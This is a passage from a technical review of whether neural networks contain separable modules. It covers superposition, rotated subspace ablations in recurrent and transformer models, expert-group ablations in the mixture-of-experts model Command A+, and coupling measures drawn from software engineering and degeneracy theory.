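Layers with a ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero, are much more restrictive. If the rotated network had a ReLU after its hidden layer, inputs of 1 and 3 would make *h*₁ equal to −1.41, the ReLU would replace this with zero, and both outputs would be 2. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) identifies which maps each kind of layer allows. A ReLU layer allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Reordering only relabels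 the graph, so all of the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders of the digit reader's 100 hidden neurons have the same n-cut. Rescaling can change the n-cut, as noted earlier, but it doesn't mix neurons.

Neurons in a ReLU layer therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that something in the design encourages functions to line up with the axes. In theory, the residual stream should have no privileged basis, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that it has one in practice. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that adjusts its step size separately for each weight. But this does not make the axes a reliable guide to function. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examined small transformers, proposes that copies trained from different random initial weights compute the same function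 in rotated versions of the stream. If so, a coupling score based on single coordinates could differ between two copies that do the same thing.

### More features than neurons

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee one function per neuron. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues examined neurons in a small language model and found that each responded to 3.6 recognizable patterns on average.

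Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or Hebrew text. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. If features are rarely active at the same time, a network can give each its own direction and tolerate some interference between them.

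Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

When the features were usually all active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbors and −0.81 to those of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative constant *b* can cancel much of the 0.31.

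The pentagon is a harder problem for coupling metrics than the rotated network, where a change of coordinates fully separated the two functions. No change of coordinates can give five features separate axes in two dimensions. Ablating one feature's direction also weakens the other four. Before the ReLU and the constant are applied, the readings of its two neighbors fall from 1 to 0.90, and those of the other two fall from 1 to 0.35.

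Superposition also distorts measures of coupling between features, even if a researcher has identified the features correctly. Ideally, this network would copy each feature to its own output, with no links between different features. The actual matrix *W*ᵀ*W* has 20 such links, which make up about 69% of the total weight. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these links interference weights. They are real connections, but they don't help the network and may harm it. In a network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, most of the useful weights were large, but in a more realistic version the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't cleanly separate them. Comparing two networks trained from different random weights helped to distinguish the two kinds, since the useful weights were positive in both networks while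 the interference weights were unrelated between them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

### Fitting a map and ablating what it finds

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether a change of coordinates can separate functions in trained networks. They multiplied a layer's activations *h* by a matrix *Q* and divided the result into three blocks:

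*z* = *Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest]

Training adjusts *Q* so that *z*_A is enough to perform one task and *z*_B another. The last block takes everything else.

They tried three kinds of map. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can succeed only if the two tasks already use different neurons. An orthogonal map can rotate the space but keeps all lengths and angles. An invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit on how uneven the stretching is.

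Their main test used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that require different computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. At every time step they set one block to zero, converted the activations back with the inverse of *Q*, and let the network continue. They wanted a double dissociation, in which ablating each block harms its own task and spares the other. Their index is

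max(smaller drop on a block's own task − larger drop on the other task, 0)

Suppose ablating block A lowers accuracy on its own task by 60 points and on the other task by 10, while ablating block B lowers accuracy on its own task by 50 points and on the other task by 5. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

Some of the networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps each activation to a value between −1 and 1.

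| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much more they vary in one task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, neurons worked reasonably well as modules. In the tanh networks, ablating groups of neurons produced no double dissociation, and searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation raised it much further, and an invertible map raised it further still. A researcher who tested only neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks had no modules for these tasks.

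The separation is still incomplete. The intact networks are right more than 95% of the time on these tasks, and a network that responds in a random direction is right about 20% of the time, so reducing one task at a time to guessing would give an index of at least 0.75. Rotating the two subspaces into ordinary neurons would also change what the network computes, because its layers use tanh. The subspaces can carry separate signals from one step to the next, but tanh acts on the neurons, where the signals mix.

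Rotation does not always help. Saha and colleagues trained ten other tanh networks to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero at every subspace size they tried. An invertible map with 15 dimensions for each function gave 0.28, while reducing a task to guessing would give at most about 0.37. The table shows typical accuracies.

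| Ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Color subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so removing the motion subspace nearly destroys the ability to report motion but hardly affects color. The last row shows that both functions also depend on activity outside their subspaces. The index ignores this shared activity, although a programmer would consider two modules indirectly connected if both relied on the same third module.

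### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to vision and language models, separating the content of an image from its artistic style, and the grammar of a sentence from its meaning. They took an image or sentence, found its nearest neighbors within each subspace, and checked what the neighbors had in common with it. These experiments measured retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes the functions as dissociating under ablation.

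The image experiment used photographs rendered in the styles of different paintings, so every test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The style ratio is the number of same-style images among the 99 nearest neighbors in the style subspace, divided by the number in the content subspace. The content ratio swaps style and content in this definition. A ratio of 1 means that the subspaces don't differ on that measure.

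The sentence test was to find one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammatical form but different words, or one sentence with the same form among 70 paraphrases. The score is the share of retrieval accuracy lost by using the wrong subspace. The results below are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, and GPT-2 XL, a language model. The sentence scores are based on only the nearest neighbor.

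| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The pattern resembled that of the tanh networks and held for most of the other vision models. ResNets were the main exception, with ratios of at most about 1.25 under an invertible map.

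Retrieval shows that one can read the two kinds of information separately, but not that the network uses them separately. In the motion and color networks, for example, Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variation, and another accounted for 76% of the variation in color. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues name ablation as the natural next test for the vision and language models.

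### Whether the network uses the separation

A matrix that can stretch and skew 256 activations has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might separate the functions in a way that the network itself does not. If the map is unrestricted, the search becomes meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some map will match any algorithm to any network, and it reports near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights. Saha and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which are far more limited but still flexible.

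Their controls are good evidence that a flexible map can't produce a dissociation from just any data. In the motion and color networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The method also failed where it should. When two of the 11 tasks shared their main computation, the best index under any setting was 0.05. In a vision model, the method could not separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit it showed, which makes sense because the content determines the digit.

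They do not rule out a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found with interventions on subspaces. Suppose neuron *a* is 1 when the right answer is Paris and −1 when it is Rome, but later layers don't use it. Neuron *b* is always 0, but a positive value would push the model towards Paris. An intervention on the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), replaces the Rome prompt's position along that direction with the Paris prompt's. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers Paris. The intervention has used information from a neuron that doesn't affect the output to activate one the model doesn't normally use.

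Setting the direction to zero causes a similar problem, since it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and so also activates *b*. An ablation can therefore disrupt a task through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Fitting to shuffled answers does not test for this, because the problem arises only if the direction varies with the task, and fitting would find such a direction only with the true answers.

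The recurrent networks may be less vulnerable to this problem than transformers. Makelov and colleagues found it in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of transformers, which have more neurons than the stream they write to has dimensions, so many directions in a layer have no effect on that stream. In the networks of Saha and colleagues, 256 neurons feed back into the same 256, so every direction can have an effect. Saha and colleagues also fitted their maps to perform the tasks rather than to maximize the damage from ablation, although they did use an estimate of the dissociation to choose among saved versions of the maps. For the 11-task networks, they started each invertible map from the fitted rotation, so this selection favored the invertible map, and the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is weaker evidence than the rise from 0.00 to 0.37.

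### Subjects and languages in larger models

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) give a reason to doubt that information that can be read from a network must belong to a separable part of it. They studied three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights each and 939,008 neurons in total in the layers between attention steps. They compared four academic subjects, including biomedicine and quantitative reasoning, and separately compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

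For each neuron, they calculated each domain's share of its average activity, which is 25% if the neuron is equally active on all four domains. They set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons, then silenced the 2% with the highest share for a given domain. From the resulting damage, they subtracted the damage caused by silencing a random set of the same size.

No neuron had more than 60% of its activity on a single academic subject. Silencing a subject's neurons harmed that subject more than the others, but at most 2.4 times as much on average. Yet a linear classifier could identify the subject from the activations with more than 85% accuracy.

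The results for languages and code were very different. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% threshold. Silencing a domain's neurons reduced the probability that the models gave to the correct next token by a factor of about 6 to 29 on average, depending on the model, and had almost no effect on the other three domains. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate groups of neurons form where the training data falls into separate groups of words and symbols. This fits their results, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

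Sets of neurons for different subjects had a Jaccard index of at most 0.016, and those for different languages at most 0.003, while random sets of this size would have about 0.01. A coupling score based on shared neurons would therefore make the subjects look almost completely separate, although ablation shows that they are not. Ablation results also depend on which abilities one tests. Silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. Each accuracy comes from only 150 problems, but the drop appeared in all three models.

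Armstrong and colleagues tested only neurons, so their failure to separate academic subjects does not contradict Saha and colleagues. The subjects might occupy separate subspaces, as the tasks did in the tanh networks. The classifier's success doesn't show whether they do, since the network may not use the directions the classifier relies on.

The result is compatible with large language models having groups of neurons specialized for different kinds of thinking. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). They chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their activity. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain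 by 25.9%, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

Some of this gap probably comes from similar tasks within a domain, such as arithmetic in different formats. Tasks in different domains shared 3.0% of their top neurons, compared with 12.9% within a domain, but even 3.0% is far more than the roughly 0.05% expected for random sets of this size. Han and colleagues found specialized neurons for reasoning, while Armstrong and colleagues found none for academic subjects. Han and colleagues used larger models, different domains and a different way of choosing neurons, and it's unclear which of these explains the difference in results. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing neurons by activity may miss some that matter.

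### Grouping by inputs or by outputs

Clustering neurons by their behavior instead of their weights doesn't avoid the problem of rotation. Lange and colleagues, whose digit networks appeared in the section on clustering, used eight measures of how similar two neurons are. Four are upstream measures, based on how inputs affect the neurons, and four are downstream measures, based on how the neurons affect the output. One of each kind is

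*S*_up = |average of (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*ᵢ)(*h*ⱼ − *h̄*ⱼ)|

*S*_down = |average of Σₖ (∂*y*ₖ/∂*h*ᵢ)(∂*y*ₖ/∂*h*ⱼ)|

where the averages run over the images and *h̄*ᵢ is neuron *i*'s average activity. *S*_up is high if the two neurons tend to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions. *S*_down is high if changing either one shifts the output scores in a similar or an opposite way.

If the inputs of the two-input network are unrelated and have equal variance, both measures are zero for its two hidden neurons before and after the rotation. By both measures, the rotated neurons are therefore unrelated, even though each one now contributes to both outputs.

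Lange and colleagues recognized that their scores depend on the axes. Penalizing squared weights raised *Q*, although they had predicted little effect because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. One possible reason for the increase is that their networks used ReLUs, which don't allow rotations, so the penalty could favor some arrangements of neurons over others.

An example of the mismatch between upstream and downstream clusters mentioned earlier would be two neurons that respond to the same pen stroke but support different digits. Upstream measures usually agreed with each other on which neurons belonged together, as did downstream measures. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, but much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, so downstream agreement partly reflects the networks' design.

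Subspaces could differ in the same way. Saha and colleagues found subspaces in the vision and language models by comparing responses to different inputs, which is an upstream method. The small digit networks give some reason to expect that later layers divide the same activations differently, but only intervening on those layers could show whether they do.

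## Ablating groups of experts in Command A+

The networks in the last section had no built-in modules for separate functions, so researchers had to search for groups of neurons or subspaces. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers divide most of the weights into blocks called experts. If any parts of a language model work like software modules, experts are obvious candidates.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

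An ordinary transformer layer has an attention step followed by a block of neurons that processes each token (a word or part of one) separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. The router reads the token's current list of numbers, *x*, and gives each expert a share *g*ᵢ, with all the shares adding up to 1. Only the *k* experts with the highest shares run, and the layer computes

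*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), over those *k* experts

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. The model then adds *y* to the residual stream, which all the layers share.

Designers use experts mainly to save computation. Command A+, an open model that Cohere released in May 2026, has 218 billion weights but uses only 25 billion at a time, according to its documentation page, *Command A+* (2026). Each layer has 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token, and one more that always runs.

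A router left to itself may send most tokens to a few experts, as in the small image networks with competing modules. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for unequal use. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common version:

*L*_balance = *n* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is its average share. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when use is equal and close to *n* when one expert takes nearly everything. Neither this penalty nor the ordinary loss rewards an expert for handling a recognizable subject. In the standard model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison, the router mostly grouped tokens by type, such as prepositions or definite articles, so a single document used experts from many groups.

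### Six groups and two tests

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts in Command A+ work as modules. They recorded which experts the router used for six kinds of text: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. For each kind, they chose the 16 experts with the highest lift, meaning those the router used most for that kind of text relative to text in general. They fixed the groups and their expected functions before ablating anything, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

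To ablate a group, they blocked the router from choosing the group's experts in any layer. The router then picked eight from the remaining 112, so the ablation measured what the other experts could not replace. They measured the damage as the rise in the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

A group counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, ablating it had to harm its own subject by more than two standard deviations above the average harm from ablating about ten random groups of 16 experts. Second, the intended effect had to be at least three times the worst side effect, which was measured on other languages for the language groups and on other abilities for the rest. The looser test applied these conditions to the measured values. The conservative test used 95% confidence intervals,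 taking the low end for the intended effect and the high end for the side effect.

| Group | Rise in loss on its own subject | Limit from random groups | Worst side effect | Looser test | Conservative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
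| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Ablating the Arabic group cut the typical probability of the correct next token on Arabic text by a factor of six and damaged other languages much less. The Arabic group was the only one to pass the conservative test. Three groups passed the looser test, but Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009, so the count could easily have been two or four.

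Salomone and colleagues first used a version of the model with compressed weights. When they repeated the experiment with uncompressed weights, Arabic was again the only group to pass the conservative test, and Spanish now narrowly failed the looser one.

Failing the conservative test is weak evidence that a group is not a module. The mathematics group failed even though its side effect was 22% of its intended effect, a smaller share than the Arabic group's 24%. It failed because both effects were small relative to their measurement uncertainty, which more test text might have reduced.

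The rule also doesn't account for the damage that removing any 16 experts would do to other subjects. Ablating the Spanish group raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is below the limit of 0.64 from random groups. The supposed leak from Spanish into Arabic is therefore within the range of damage from random groups, as is the effect of the mathematics group on general reasoning. Subtracting the average damage from random groups, as Armstrong and colleagues did with neurons, would have given a fairer measure of selectivity.

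### How the verdicts changed

The language results in the table come from Wikipedia articles. The Spanish group was clearly selective on an earlier set of short passages but did worse on Wikipedia. Salomone and colleagues suggest at one point that this is because it shares experts with the Arabic group. But each group contains 16 of the 128 experts, and the two share only 2, the number expected by chance.

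The mathematics group passed the looser test when judged by the loss on correct solutions. But its effect on the number of problems solved was far from selective, since ablating it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions. However, the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so a fall of 16 points means four more wrong answers.

Ablating the code group had no measurable effect on how well the model solved 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 and on the text of mathematics problems by 0.62. These experts may help the model predict the wording of programming problems without being needed to solve them. Salomone and colleagues caution that 60 problems are too few to rule out a small effect on solving them.

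Salomone and colleagues suggest that the Arabic group passed because Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. This fits the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who found specialized neurons for languages but not for academic subjects. But Chinese also has its own script, and the Chinese group failed both tests. Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why Arabic is special.

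Their choice of groups may also have hidden some specialization. For each group, they appear to have blocked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special relation to expert 30 in the next, since renumbering the experts within a layer doesn't change the model. Choosing the experts separately in each layer might produce more selective groups.

Smaller units might also help. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that single experts are a useful unit of analysis. The researchers wrote descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE, a small open model, and created test prompts from them. On prompts written for a given expert, that expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of cases with prompts written for other experts, the router did not choose it. The test measured each expert's direct contribution to the output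 without removing any experts, so it does not show that the model needs these experts.

Han and colleagues, whose neuron study is described in the last section, got more selective results for broad abilities. In each of their four domains, the average side effect on other domains was at most about 26% of the effect within the domain. The comparison with Command A+ is loose because they averaged the side effects instead of taking the worst. Still, it suggests an ability can have its own neurons even if no group of whole experts is specific to it.

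Salomone and colleagues checked that their method could detect modules by applying it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between groups of experts with the Jaccard index. In Qwen3, the average overlap was 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the averages were 0.49 and 0.40, so its router separated languages from tasks much less.

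This positive control shows that the method can detect separation in routing. The reported comparison uses only overlap, so it does not validate the ablation test. The study also had no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, to measure how often a group would pass by chance. The results come from one model, so they can't be used to estimate how common modules are in others.

### Whether routing predicts the effect of ablation

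Developers who want a smaller model often delete experts that score low on some measure of activity, assuming these matter least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption in three models. Their test is the nearest counterpart to validating a software metric against defects, because they computed each metric from the model's normal operation and then checked it against an outcome they measured separately. Size doesn't confound their comparisons within a layer, because the experts they compared there are all the same size.

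They tested four metrics: how often the router chooses an expert, the average share it gets when chosen, the typical size of its output, and how much that output varies. With five layers in each model, this made 60 tests. In each test, they took 200 positions in a text. Of the experts running there, they ablated the one with the highest score on the metric, then separately the one with the lowest, and compared the rise in loss. If the metric worked, removing the highest-scoring expert would usually raise the loss more.

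The effect size, Cohen's *d* (the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences), stayed below 0.23 in all 60 tests. No result met the criterion for success, which was to pass a *t*-test with a threshold adjusted for the number of tests and to give the same result in a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values.

The metrics may contain some information. Engmann and colleagues describe the direction of the effects as inconsistent, but the effect for the size of an expert's output was positive in 14 of 15 tests, which is unlikely to be chance. The average *d* was only about 0.06, though. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the expert with the larger output would matter more about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

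Engmann and colleagues ran a control to show that their test could detect a real effect. They ranked experts by the share the router gave them for the specific token, which should be more informative than an average over the whole text. Only one of 15 tests passed the adjusted *t*-test, with a *d* of 0.23 in the last layer of OLMoE. That test's Wilcoxon *p*-value was 0.019, above the adjusted threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed a nearly identical effect (*d* = 0.22) for one of the four metrics because its Wilcoxon *p*-value was 0.036. The control is therefore weak evidence that the method would have detected a useful metric.

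Redundancy may explain why nothing predicted the damage well. In five of the six OLMoE layers tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by no more than 0.083. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.43, mostly because of large errors on a minority of tokens. If almost any expert in a layer can be removed without much harm, a metric has little to predict, as a coupling metric would in a program with almost no faults. Engmann and colleagues argue that this is why methods for deleting experts often work whichever metric they use.

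Routing was more informative in Command A+. For five of the six groups chosen by lift, removing the group harmed performance on its own subject more than removing random groups did. Lift measures how much the router prefers an expert for one subject, whereas Engmann and colleagues averaged their metrics over all the text. Salomone and colleagues also removed 16 experts from every layer at once, which leaves fewer redundant experts to compensate. Routing can help locate experts that matter for a subject, but it did not predict whether removing them would also harm performance on other subjects.

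All of these metrics measure activity, so they are closer to counting how often a program calls a class than to CBO. Neither study tested whether coupling between experts predicted side effects.

### Boundaries without interfaces

Parnas recommended software modules whose interfaces stay fixed while programmers change the code behind them. Experts also have boundaries, but nobody specifies which parts of an expert's behavior the rest of the model may depend on.

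An expert's internal neurons are private, because no other component reads them directly. An engineer could rebuild the inside of an expert without affecting the rest of the model, as long as its output stayed the same for every input. But that output goes into the residual stream, where every later layer can use any aspect of it. If all 32 layers of Command A+ have experts, one in the first layer can influence 3,968 experts in later layers, and also which of them run, since their routers read the same stream. The closest software equivalent is a set of modules that share memory, which Stevens and colleagues warned about in 1974.

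Training makes this worse because it adjusts all the experts together. Suppose an expert overstates some quantity by 10%, and a later layer learns to divide it by 1.1, so the final answer is correct. If an engineer then corrects the expert alone, the answer becomes about 9% too low. A programmer could use the interface to determine which module was wrong, but here the only specification is that the whole model should predict text well.

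*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes the same problem in larger systems that contain machine learning models. The paper calls it entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if the values of one input to a model change, retraining may change the weights on all the other inputs. The paper also warns about undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Even an improvement to the model can harm those systems. Every later layer in a transformer resembles an undeclared consumer of an expert's output, except that the designers know the layer is there. They still don't know what it uses.

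Sculley and colleagues also argued that interfaces are hard to add because people use machine learning when they can't fully specify the desired behavior in ordinary code. This makes it hard to write down what a component should guarantee to the others.

Their argument comes from experience with whole systems, and the slogan is too strong when applied to a model's experts. In OLMoE, removing most of the active experts from one layer usually changed very little. But without interfaces, engineers can't tell in advance which changes are safe, so they have to test the whole model after each one. In well-designed software, the interface rules out many side effects before testing.

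### Training the division in

One reply is that standard training never asks for modules, and that different training could produce them. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built models with four experts per layer, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They started from an ordinary language model and copied each whole layer four times, including its attention step. They then trained the copies in three stages:

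1. They trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples in which another language model had labeled each sentence with one of the four functions. Each expert learned from its own sentences.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained everything together on 939,000 general examples, with no labels or penalties to keep the experts apart.

The experts were still specialized after the third stage. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. All four experts are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The division was less clear elsewhere, since removing the language expert harmed performance on nearly everything and some sets of reasoning problems depended on several experts.

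Specialization reduced performance somewhat. With a base model of 3 billion weights, the modular version scored 45.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 57.2% and 58.0%. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test larger base models, so it is unclear whether the method would work at the scale of Command A+. They also tried the more common design, in which the experts share one attention step. With this design, the base model with 1 billion weights specialized as intended, but those with 1.7 and 3 billion did not.

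Wang and colleagues used a method that needs no labels. Their EMO model has 128 experts per layer, 8 of which are active for each token. During training, the router selects a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens must use experts from that pool. Because a document usually has one subject, experts that are often used together come to handle related subjects. The pool size varies randomly so the model learns to work with both small and large groups.

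This required a change to load balancing. Developers often calculate the penalty for unequal use of experts over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more documents, so that each document could use a few experts while the whole collection used all of them equally.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost, averaged over subjects, when Wang and colleagues kept only the experts most relevant to each subject.

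| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 10 | About 1 |
| 12.5% | About 15 | About 3 |

With all its experts, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the other, so training for modularity lowered scores little here. Keeping only one group of experts tests whether that group is enough for a subject, whereas Salomone and colleagues removed groups to test whether other subjects could do without them. A group could be enough for its own subject even if other subjects also need its experts.

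Neither method gives experts an interface, since the experts still write to a shared stream with no declared meaning. In a preliminary test of changing one part separately, Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further as a smaller model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts alone. Showing that the rest of the model was insulated from the change would also require checking that performance on other subjects stayed the same.

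## Choosing parts and dependencies from the network's computation

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model choose its experts, just as they choose its layers and neurons, but the network may not compute in those units. Some researchers therefore use the network's computation to identify its parts and measure how strongly they depend on each other before looking for modules. Ideally, rewriting the weights without changing the network's function would not change the result, whereas it did change the n-cut and *Q* in the rotation example.

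### Why separate modules should leave more weights free

Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this degeneracy. For example, one can rescale the neurons of any ReLU network without changing its function. Other examples depend on what the network has learned. If two neurons always have the same activation on the training data, outgoing weight can shift between them without changing the outputs on that data. If a direction in a layer has no effect on later layers, the weights that write to it can take any value.

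Each of these freedoms is a direction in weight space along which the weights can move without changing the outputs. In simple cases, the effective parameter count is the number of weights minus the number of these directions. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models that have such directions, predicts that training favors solutions with a low effective parameter count. These solutions fill a larger region of weight space, so training is more likely to find one.

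This is relevant to modules because a network can have more free directions than degrees of freedom. Suppose the loss is *w*₁², and training has reached *w*₁ = 0. Two other weights, *w*₂ and *w*₃, can then take any values without changing the loss, which gives two degrees of freedom. Now suppose the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂² and both weights are 0. Either can change alone without raising the loss, but the loss rises if both change, so the two free directions give only one degree of freedom.

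Bushnaq and colleagues argue that freedoms in two unconnected modules cannot interfere in this way, because neither module affects the other. If the second module reads some variables from inside the first, a change to the first is safe only if it also preserves those variables. The more variables the second module reads, the fewer safe changes remain. All else being equal, weakly connected modules should therefore have more degeneracy, and training should tend to produce them. Similarly, in Parnas's account of interfaces, a programmer can freely change whatever other modules don't rely on.

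The argument leads to a measure of coupling. If *w*ᵢ is the strength of the *i*th connection between two modules, and *ε* is the largest increase in loss that one is willing to ignore, coupling is

Σ log(*w*ᵢ / √*ε*), over connections stronger than √*ε*

With *ε* = 0.0001, connections of strength 0.01 or less add nothing to the measure. Ten connections of strength 0.1 count five times as much as one of strength 1, although the total strength is the same. The n-cut adds up strengths, so it would treat the two cases alike. The new measure depends more on how many separate variables cross the boundary, which is closer to the 1974 idea that coupling depends on what passes between modules. But it has no counterpart for cohesion, so a single module containing the whole network would get a perfect score.

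The argument could fail in several ways, most of which Bushnaq and colleagues point out. It counts only the freedoms inside modules, and changing the weights between modules might offer others. Modularity might also increase the effective parameter count for some unrelated reason. A task may have no modular solution with a low loss, or its non-modular solutions may so outnumber the modular ones that training usually finds a non-modular one. They call the argument heuristic, and their paper does not test it experimentally.

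### The Local Interaction Basis

In a companion paper, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned some of these ideas into a method for choosing directions in a network. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer it takes two steps:

1. It finds the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It drops those that barely vary and rescales the rest to have equal variance.
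2. It calculates how much a small change along each direction would affect the next layer, over all the data. It then rotates the directions to line up with the strongest effects, drops any that have no effect, and scales the others by the size of their effect.

The directions that remain are the nodes of a graph. An edge measures how much direction *i* in the next layer depends on direction *j* in this one:

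*A*ᵢⱼ = *f*ⱼ ∫ (∂*F*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ) d*α*, with the slope taken at *z* = *αf* and *α* going from 0 to 1

Here *f* is the layer's activations in the new directions, and *F* is the function that computes the next layer from them. The formula multiplies *f*ⱼ by the average slope as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The edge's weight is the root mean square of *A*ᵢⱼ over the data. An algorithm then groups the nodes to maximize *Q*, calculated from the logarithms of these weights. As in the work on clustering, cohesion is the edges inside groups and coupling is the edges between them, but an edge now depends on what the network computes when it runs.

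The basis also solves much of the problem with rotation. The degeneracy paper proves that an invertible linear map of a layer's activations leaves the basis unchanged, apart from flipped directions, if the next layer's weights undo the map. The proof covers an earlier version of the method, which measures effects on the network's final output, and it fails if two directions are equally important. The rotated network from two sections ago has two equally important directions if its inputs are unrelated and have equal variance. If one input varies more than the other, the method recovers the two separate paths.

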